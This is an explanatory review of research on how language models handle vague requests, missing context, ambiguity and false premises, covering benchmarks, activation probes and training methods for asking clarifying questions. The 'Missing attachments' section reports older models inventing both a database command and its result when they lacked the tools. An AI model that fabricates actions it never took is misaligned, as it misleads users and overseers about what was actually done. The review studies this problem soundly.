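Even on the vaguest requests, no model asked a clarifying question before answering more than about one time in nine. GPT-5.4 asked on 27 of these requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

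The figures in the first column are less worrying than they look. Anyone who reads "five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" can guess that the user wants a summary, and a model that guesses the same saves the user a message. Two graduate students judged that at least 96 percent of these requests needed a clarifying question, but they had seen the complete requests, and a question seems more necessary when you can see what is missing.

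The fully vague requests are a better test. The person who wrote "Palo Alto Japanese food" wanted a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and preferably with a private room, and no model could guess all that. Such requests may also be common, since Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 messages to the assistant lacked important information.

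### Missing attachments

A request can also refer to something that isn't there, such as a report the user forgot to attach. The developers' own tests of this are encouraging. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test using prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing the missing material 93.8 percent of the time. Anthropic had released this model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

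A related test gave models tasks, such as querying a database, without the tools to do them. Mythos Preview avoided pretending in 84.8 percent of cases, compared with 26.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The older models often invented both a command and its result, as if they had queried a real database.

So a model can be good at noticing a missing file and, as far as VagueBench shows, still rarely ask about a budget the user hasn't given. This makes some sense, because a model can't summarise a missing report, but it can recommend a restaurant without knowing the budget. However, nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model.

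System cards from later in 2026 contain less on the subject. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", but the honesty section doesn't test missing context separately. On factual questions without documents, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, the model in VagueBench. Sonnet 5 may not ask more clarifying questions, though, since a model can avoid inventing facts and still guess what the user wants.

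### Does a stated assumption count as a failure?

VagueBench and AbstentionBench classify replies differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. VagueBench's judge is instructed to count a reply as an answer even if it ends with an optional question. A model would therefore be counted as answering if it responded to "Palo Alto Japanese food" with three restaurants at different prices, said it had assumed dinner for two, and offered to narrow the list if the user gave a budget. AbstentionBench counts a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. A model that tells the dog's owner to multiply 5 milligrams by the dog's weight in kilograms, and asks for that weight, would probably be counted as abstaining. Because VagueBench is stricter, it probably makes models look worse than many users would judge them.

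Whether it is better to ask or to state an assumption depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the assumption is wrong and $u$ the chance that the user then fails to notice. Correcting a mistake costs $k$, and acting on one costs $L$. The expected cost of answering first is

$$p\,\big[(1-u)\,k + u\,L\big].$$

Suppose answering the model's question takes the user 1 unit of effort, and so does correcting a wrong assumption. The model's assumption is wrong half the time, and the user overlooks 5 percent of the mistakes. If a poor choice of restaurant is as bad as 10 units of effort, the expected loss when the model answers first is 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.7 units, slightly better than asking. If a wrong dose for the dog is as bad as 1,000 units, the expected loss is about 25 units, and the model should ask.

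If a model doesn't state its assumption, $u$ is much larger. VagueBench doesn't report how often the models stated their assumptions, so we can't tell how many of the replies it counts as answers were reasonable. The calculation also assumes the model handles a correction well.

### When the details arrive one at a time

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models often don't recover from an early guess. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task and split each into pieces. A conversation might begin with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Over the next few messages, a simulated user mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. By the end, the model has everything it needs. They also gave the same 15 models each original instruction in a single message and, separately,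 all its pieces together as a list.

The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the four tasks with clear right answers.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Writing Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

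Across all models and tasks, scores were 39 percent lower on average when the pieces of an instruction arrived one at a time. Models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording does not account for the drop. The two models that Laban and Hayashi tested with instructions split into only two pieces also did worse.

The models could often still do the tasks. Each model ran every conversation ten times, and the best runs were only 16 percent worse than with the original instruction. But the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. In the bad runs, a model typically proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on it after the user gave details that contradicted it.

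Repeating the information helped only partly. When the user restated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's average on the same four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when a single opening message gave all the details. The context was sufficient in both cases, but in the first it also included GPT-4o's earlier attempts. This supports the Hacker News user's habit of starting a new session from a summary when a chat has gone wrong.

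The simulated user in these conversations only supplied details, whereas a real user might object to a bad answer. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment shows that the harm from a wrong assumption can go beyond needing another message to correct it, which strengthens the case for asking first.

### A trial with real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested what happens when people without medical training describe a problem to a model. In this randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever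 they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the models named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The trial therefore did not measure what Zhang and colleagues cite it for, a fall in diagnostic accuracy from 94.9 to 34.5 percent when symptoms are underspecified. The control group did better than the people using the models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but the groups were about equal in choosing what to do.

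In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. So the score fell by about 26 points between the full description and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer. Incomplete descriptions can explain only the first loss, and perhaps not all of it. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

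Sometimes people missed the right condition even after the model had mentioned it, which is a different problem. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34 percent of them relevant, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. The simulated patients' scores didn't predict which situations real people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about the exact figures from Laban and Hayashi's simulated conversations, but it doesn't apply to how often models ask questions in VagueBench, which depends only on a model's first reply.

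Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations to see how much people left out. In 16, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, the person never did. Doctors interview patients because a patient with a headache may not know that a stiff neck matters.

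## Do models notice what is missing, and why answer anyway?

A model that answers without enough information may have missed the gap, or it may have detected some sign of it and answered anyway. Better detection would help only in the first case. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by asking models to judge a question as well as answer it, and by looking for signs of the gap in the numbers a model computes while reading.

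### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, had ten models answer 1,000 questions and, in a separate run, say whether each question was ambiguous. The questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions have more than one reading, and 575 were ambiguous while 425 were clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses.

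When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, they almost never mentioned the ambiguity. Seven models answered more than 95 percent of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86 percent. No model asked for clarification on more than 5 percent of them, even though Su and Cardie included replies that asked a clarifying question and also gave an answer.

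| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The middle column of figures suggests that this detection is much less reliable than it seems, because GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Of all the questions, 57.5 percent were ambiguous. A verdict of "ambiguous" raises the probability that a question is ambiguous to only 64 percent for GPT-4o and 71 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged that necessary, it would have asked needlessly on three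 in five of the clear questions.

The gap between judging and asking is still very large, and some of it may come from the prompt, which told the models to answer. The models are also old, from early 2025 or before.

### Why relevant text discourages questions

Su and Cardie repeated both runs with Wikipedia passages added to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones, but the models asked clarifying questions even more rarely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on roughly 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions without passages and on 2 with them. Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less when given text to read.

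Su and Cardie suspect that models take the presence of relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer. This would be natural to learn. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model infers what kind of document it is continuing, and a passage followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where questions nearly always have answers. SQuAD, a standard collection of such exercises, had no unanswerable questions until its second version.

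However, the judging scores only partly fit this explanation. With passages, GPT-4o called 62 percent of the ambiguous questions and 36 percent of the clear ones ambiguous, so the gap grew from 18 to 27 points. By this measure, nine of the ten models got better at telling the two kinds apart. The passages may also have given the models false reassurance, but they evidently gave them some evidence about which questions were clear.

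Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, isolated the effect of giving a model information it could use. Each test combined a school mathematics problem that lacked the information needed to answer its question with one invented premise. In one problem, Jones has 14 items to sell and the price is missing. When the question began with the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total in dollars. When the premise was instead that Jones sells each item for \$3, the model multiplied and answered \$42. The problem supported neither premise, but only the second supplied the missing price.

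Across four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, a usable premise lowered the share of replies that pointed out the problem by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised the share that committed to an answer by 9 to 37 points.

Answering \$42 is defensible. A person who says "given that Jones sells each of them for \$3" has arguably stipulated the price, and Madiraju accepts that going along with it is normal in conversation. Some replies to questions about a passage are harder to excuse, because the model attributed the invented premise to the passage. The habit also becomes riskier when the premise comes from a web page that an agent has retrieved, because then nobody has stipulated it. The experiment shows fairly well that these models object when the prompt gives them nothing to answer from, but do so much less reliably when it supplies an unsupported premise.

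### A direction for "unanswerable"

A model's output is only indirect evidence of what it has registered. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) examined the activations of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token in each layer. Each prompt contained a passage, a question, and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. In one example, the passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic.

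Their method has four steps:

1. Record the activations just before the model starts its reply, for many answerable and many unanswerable questions.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, $v$, that points from "answerable" toward "unanswerable". Each layer and position gives its own candidate.
3. Add each candidate to the activations on some further questions, and keep the one that most increases the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable".
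4. For a new question with activations $h$, compute the score $h \cdot \hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. A high score means that the question looks unanswerable.

On one dataset, RepLiQA, this score caught 96 percent of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 91 percent for Gemma. Given the same instruction, the models themselves abstained on only 33 to 42 percent of them. So in many cases where the model answered, its activations contained information about the gap.

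Lavi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha\hat{v}$. The table gives averages over both models and four datasets.

| Intervention | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Direction added ($\alpha = 2$) | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Direction subtracted ($\alpha = -2$) | 19.4% | 2.0% |

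This shows that the direction can control whether these models abstain, but it's weaker evidence that they normally use it to decide. Adding the direction made the models abstain on nearly every answerable question too, so it didn't help them tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A strong effect was also to be expected, because Lavi and colleagues had chosen the direction for how strongly it made the models produce the word "unanswerable", and they measured the effect on the same validation questions they had used to choose it.

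The scores and the intervention are more convincing together because the same direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions and can make a model abstain. This most likely means that these small models detect that a passage lacks the answer, but the signal is often too weak to change the reply.

### False premises in everyday questions

The signal is much fainter when a question rests on a false assumption. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) studied five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using questions from CREPE, a collection drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE have a false premise, and Wagner used 500 of those and 500 without one.

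The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen false-premise question is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Source of the score | Result |
|:--|--:|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The words in the question, without any language model | 0.59 |
| Asking the model outright whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
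| The model's activations | 0.69–0.78 |

As in the work of Lavi and colleagues, the activations held more information than the replies, but a score of 0.78 is still far from perfect. The activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 on another dataset, SelfAware, but that may partly reflect how the questions are worded. A simple count of the words in the question already reached 0.87 there, because many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical and worded differently from ordinary trivia. Wording helps much less on CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum. The directions of Lavi and colleagues also did poorly on CREPE.

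Lavi and colleagues altered the activations but Wagner did not, so Wagner's results can't show whether the signal influences the answer. The comparison also somewhat favours the activations, because the program reading them learned from labelled examples, while the model judging the premise got none.

Wagner then tested two of the models on such questions. By default, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Qwen2.5-7B openly challenged any of 120 false premises. When instructed to point out false assumptions, Llama challenged 74 percent of the false premises and 57 percent of the sound ones, in one case wrongly stating that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen challenged 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound ones, so its challenges did not distinguish between the two.

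If a quarter of users' questions have a false premise, as in CREPE, only about 30 percent of Llama's challenges would be aimed at one:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.74}{0.25 \times 0.74 + 0.75 \times 0.57} \approx 0.30.$$

A model that challenged questions at random would get 25 percent. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues on similar grounds that checking premises poorly makes a model worse at ordinary questions, which are the majority. When these models didn't challenge a false premise, it was mostly because they hadn't noticed it.

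Whether a model notices a false premise also depends on how the question presents it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that Minerva-7B, a small model, tends to accept a falsehood when the question is about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" When the prompt states the same falsehood openly and then asks for the truth, the model answers correctly. The relevant fact is in its weights, but a question about population doesn't prompt the model to use it.

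### How many facts are missing?

Even a model that detects missing information may not identify how much is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a test that measures this with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The model can request missing facts over several turns.

They call a set of unknown facts sufficient if learning them settles the answer, whatever the facts turn out to be. The number $k$ is the size of the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the task is to identify an animal that can swim, and four candidates remain:

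| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| Shark | Yes | Depends on the species | No |
| Dolphin | No | No | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No |

Any two of these traits can leave two animals that fit equally well. Without the last column, for instance, a penguin looks like a turtle. Identifying every animal requires all three traits, so $k = 3$. Some animals can be identified sooner, such as a shark, which takes only the question about gills. Huang and colleagues give the penguin as an animal that takes all three questions. That is true if the questions follow the order of the table, but asking about feathers first would identify it immediately, whereas the turtle takes all three in any order.

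In the logic problems, Huang and colleagues first asked the models how many facts were missing, with options from zero to four and "not sure". The models answered "zero" in only 0.6 percent of cases. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, although two of the options were lower and two were higher.

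The 0.6 percent figure probably overstates how well the models notice missing facts in ordinary use. Asking how many facts are missing strongly suggests that some are, and every problem in this test did lack at least one. A test also needs complete problems, because a model may report gaps that don't exist, just as GPT-4o tends to call clear questions ambiguous.

The models were even worse at saying which facts they needed. When they could choose up to four, no model picked exactly the right set more than 40 percent of the time with two facts missing, or more than 20 percent with three. Telling them how many to choose helped only a little. Weak reasoning didn't cause these failures, since the models solved the logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied all the necessary facts.

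Models also often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. In some of the mathematics problems, a limit of one question per turn led them to quit early and guess. A bad first question did less harm, since in the logic problems 12 of 14 models scored at most 5 points lower when only their second question was useful than when their first was.

Huang and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote before their first question. Models that mentioned the relevant facts there were more likely to recover from a bad first question and to end up with everything they needed. Saying that information was missing made almost no difference. In medicine, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every fact. The order matters because, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination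 should come next.

A model can therefore detect that something is missing, respond with a sensible question, and still give the user advice without enough information. For example, it might check whether a headache patient has a fever but not whether they have a stiff neck.

### When guessing pays

Models may answer anyway partly because of how developers score them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes this argument. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing has the higher average score whenever $p$ is above zero.

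Now suppose that an error costs $c$ points. Answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is better than zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The penalty for a wrong answer has to be $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points to make abstaining the better choice below 75 percent confidence. A model that is 60 percent sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025 preprint) prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which raises the threshold to 80 percent.

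The penalty can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, but one abstains on the remaining 40 while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 points |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

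Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the preprint examines, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that the benchmarks AA-Omniscience and FACTS now take abstention into account, and that several training methods reward it.

The argument applies directly to missing documents. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested were often right even with insufficient context, so a test without penalties would have rewarded them for never abstaining. The argument applies less directly to vague requests. The preprint mentions a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the prompt makes that answer wrong, so it isn't an error under the theory. Still, a benchmark that grades only the first reply gives no more credit for a clarifying question than for a wrong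 answer.

### Raters, single replies and the evidence for each cause

Human ratings may also make models more likely to answer without asking for missing details. In much of post-training, people compare replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who sees "Palo Alto Japanese food" followed by either three restaurants or a question about the budget may well prefer the restaurants, not knowing that the user needs a private room for a business dinner.

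Training on single replies would add to this, because a question helps only after the user responds. Suppose an immediate answer has a 40 percent chance of satisfying the user, and an answer after one question has a 90 percent chance. If the trouble of replying is as bad for the user as a 10-point drop in that chance, asking is worth 0.8 over the whole conversation and answering immediately is worth 0.4. But if the reward depends only on whether the first reply satisfies the user, asking scores 0 and answering still scores 0.4, so training would discourage a question that doubles the value of the conversation.

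Some of these explanations have much more evidence than others. The arithmetic of scoring is certain, but it shows what a model that maximised its score would do, and a chatbot talking to a user isn't taking a test. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the work, called it "entirely theoretical". The scoring rule can explain how models behave in ordinary conversations only if it shaped them during training, either as the reward itself or because developers chose whatever raised their benchmark scores.

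One way to test this is to state the rule in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) did this with twelve versions of small open models. The models abstained often when a line in the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain". But raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent, which should have made them more cautious, changed their abstention rate by less than a percentage point. Moon also reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the required confidence rose, but at 75 and 90 percent all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. So models don't seem to work out whether a guess is worthwhile and then act on the result. If scoring causes the guessing, it probably does so through habits formed in training.

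The best direct evidence for such habits comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that the Tülu 3 models abstained less after training that rewarded verifiable answers, though this is only one model family.

The evidence on raters' preferences is less direct. Moon found that models were 9.3 points more overconfident on multiple-choice questions after training on preferences. But Moon compared released models without running a controlled experiment, and overconfidence about an answer isn't the same as reluctance to ask a question. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards what raters find helpful, but they didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

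Training on single replies is the least certain of these causes, because neither Su and Cardie nor Moon varied it. A developer could test it by training two copies of one model, rewarding one for its first reply and the other for the whole conversation, and counting how often each asks for missing information.

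## What gets a model to ask or abstain?

Nearly every request leaves something out, so a model that asked about every gap would be as tiresome as one that never asked. Whether the model should ask depends, as with the restaurant and the dog's medicine, on how likely a wrong guess is and how serious the consequences would be.

### The price of a question

Suppose a user tells a model to "tidy up" a spreadsheet, which could mean fixing the formatting or removing duplicate rows. A wrong guess costs the user ten minutes, and a question costs one. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $q$ the cost of a question. Asking is better when

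$$pL > q, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{q}{L}.$$

Here the threshold is 10 percent. If the two readings have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, guessing wastes four minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the probabilities are 95 and 5 percent, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the model should act on the more likely reading and state its assumption.

The calculation assumes that the user can answer. If users can answer only one time in five, a question saves 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 minutes on average, so guessing is still better even at the 60/40 split. When nobody can supply the missing fact and a wrong guess would do real harm, the model should abstain.

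### A game with a price on questions

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this trade-off well. A model plays a game in which it builds structures from coloured blocks, following 20 instructions from each of two speakers. Twelve of each speaker's 20 instructions omit a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asks for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack beside it, without giving the second stack's height.

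The natural guess is three again. Such guesses are always right for one speaker, Pia, but only four times in twelve for the other, Lisa. The model sees the intended structure after every round, so it can learn which speaker to trust. It earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one and loses 5 for asking a question.

A guess that is right with probability $g$ earns $20g - 10$ points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better when $g$ is below 75 percent. A player who knew the speakers would ask about all of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's.

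The scores in the table follow from the reported averages and the rules of the game. The last three rows show players who never make a building mistake.

| Player | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Score |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
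| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

All three models scored below a careful builder who never asks. Gemini asked about nearly every gap but got about six of the 40 structures wrong, so it didn't always use the answers properly. It scored lower than GPT-5.1, which hardly asked.

In a separate run, GPT-5.1 rated its own confidence on a scale from 1 to 4. Its ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, so it had detected the difference, but it still asked Lisa nothing. In a pilot where questions were free, the models asked about almost every gap, which suggests that price affects how often they ask. Who was speaking made hardly any difference.

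### Giving a model permission to ask

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with the complete and vague requests in VagueBench. Their system prompt said the model could ask questions, one at a time, when it thought they were necessary. They compared this prompt with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that uses extra computation to plan what to ask, and with two kinds of training.

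| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, fully vague requests | Asked, complete requests | Missing facts gained per question, fully vague requests |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Permission to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.41 |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.80 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.87 |

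When permitted to ask questions, the model did so on 118 of 250 fully vague requests and 107 of 250 complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When only the goal was obscured, it asked on 38.4 percent of requests, less often than on complete ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability to ask and that the prompt revealed it. The results do show that the model will ask when permitted, but they give little evidence that it can distinguish requests that need a question from those that don't.

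Asking questions indiscriminately can still be worthwhile if vague requests are common. Suppose guessing wastes four minutes on average when a request is vague and none when it is complete, while a question takes one minute. Letting the model ask then saves time overall if more than about 23 percent of requests are vague, which is probably true of real messages. This assumes that one question is enough to get the missing information, but the prompted model needed between two and three to obtain a single missing fact.

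### Training a model to ask

DialogGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several possible questions at the same point in a conversation. It works in five steps:

1. **Start with a vague request whose missing facts are known.** For "Palo Alto Japanese food", these include the area, the occasion and the budget.
2. **Generate possible questions.** A stronger model, GLM-5.1, sees the missing facts and proposes several questions. A simulated user answers each one, and software records which facts the answer reveals.
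3. **Build a graph of the conversation.** Each point in the graph is a set of known facts, and each question leads from one point to another. Asking about the budget and then the area leads to the same point as asking in the opposite order, so the software merges the two.
4. **Score each question.** The score combines the facts gained immediately with a look-ahead value, which estimates how well the conversation will go from there.
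5. **Train the model on the questions.** Those that score better than the alternatives at the same point get more weight.

For a question that reveals $n$ new facts, the score is

$$R = \alpha \min(n, n_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_k - \lambda T_k\right).$$

The first term rewards new facts up to a maximum, $n_{\max}$. The second averages over $K$ sampled continuations of the conversation. For continuation $k$, $F_k$ measures how well the facts available at the end match what the user wanted, $T_k$ is the number of questions, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per question. A question that reveals nothing gets the average look-ahead value at that point minus $\lambda$.

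A question's weight in training is $e^{(R-\mu)/(\beta\sigma)}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at one point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours the best questions. In this invented example, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.15$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Question | New facts | Immediate reward | Look-ahead value | Total | Weight |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
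| Which area, and what is the occasion? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
| What is your budget? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Do you like sushi? | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

The question about area and occasion gets more than eleven times the weight of the one about sushi. The software generates all the conversations beforehand, so training doesn't need to run a simulated user at every step, which would take a lot of computation.

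Both parts of the score help. Without the look-ahead value, the final answers to fully vague requests covered less of what the user wanted, and F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Without the immediate reward, the model learned less from each question, especially when only the goal was obscured.

Zhang and colleagues say the model learned not to ask needlessly because low-value questions get low scores, but this doesn't follow from the formula. If all the questions at some point are equally useless, each scores the average and gets a weight of 1, so training still makes them more likely. A better explanation may be that the model also learned from conversations that end with an answer. Imitating the best conversations in the graph was enough to bring asking on complete requests down to 6.4 percent, nearly as low as DialogGRPO's 5.2 percent. Most of the improvement on vague requests also came with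 imitation, so the data probably mattered more than the scoring.

### How well the training carries over

The trained model asked far less often on AmbigQA, the set of trivia questions that Su and Cardie used. Training raised the share of ambiguous questions that Qwen3.5-27B asked about from 1.1 to 16.3 percent. The same training raised the share for Google's Gemma3-27B from 1.1 to 34.4 percent. Judging from Qwen's scores, about two thirds of the items it asked about were ambiguous. That isn't much better than choosing at random, since 57.5 percent of the items in Su and Cardie's sample were ambiguous.

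One possible reason is that VagueBench's vague requests look incomplete. Many are fragments of five to ten tokens, and the same procedure produced the requests for training and testing. "Who played Annie?" is a complete sentence, and recognizing that it is ambiguous requires knowledge of several films. On MultiWOZ, a test of booking and travel conversations, training raised Qwen's success rate from 11.4 to 24.7 percent, still well below the 39.9 percent that GPT-5.4 reached without this training.

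The simulated user also makes questioning look easier than it is. It answers correctly whenever a question matches a missing fact, and it never gets annoyed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its preferences are also fixed from the start, unlike those of the couple planning a week in Lisbon. A complete request in VagueBench contains about six facts, and a fully vague one lacks nearly five of them. At 0.87 facts per question, the trained model would need five or six questions to recover them all. If each question took a minute, the user would spend more than five minutes to avoid a ten-minute mistake.

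The training didn't harm the model's other abilities, at least on six standard tests in areas such as programming and mathematics. It also worked on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which asked on 1.2 percent of fully vague requests before the training and 82.0 percent after.

### Agents can look before they ask

An agent can often search or read files, which is easier than asking. It can find a function by searching the code, but the code may not show what the user wants the function to do.

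*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 real issues from public Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each issue by removing details such as code samples and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a simulated user who knew the missing details. In the last case, the prompt required them to ask.

Asking questions helped every model, but none did as well as it did with the full issue. With the short issue and answers from the user, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 percent as many.

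Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made asking optional. In a neutral prompt, they told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one, that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often the agents asked.

| Model | Neutral prompt, short issue | Neutral prompt, full issue | Strong prompt, short issue | Strong prompt, full issue |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
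| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same sentence made Claude Sonnet 4 more discerning about when to ask, made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek stop asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves programming problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who adds such a line to a prompt therefore has to test it on the model they use.

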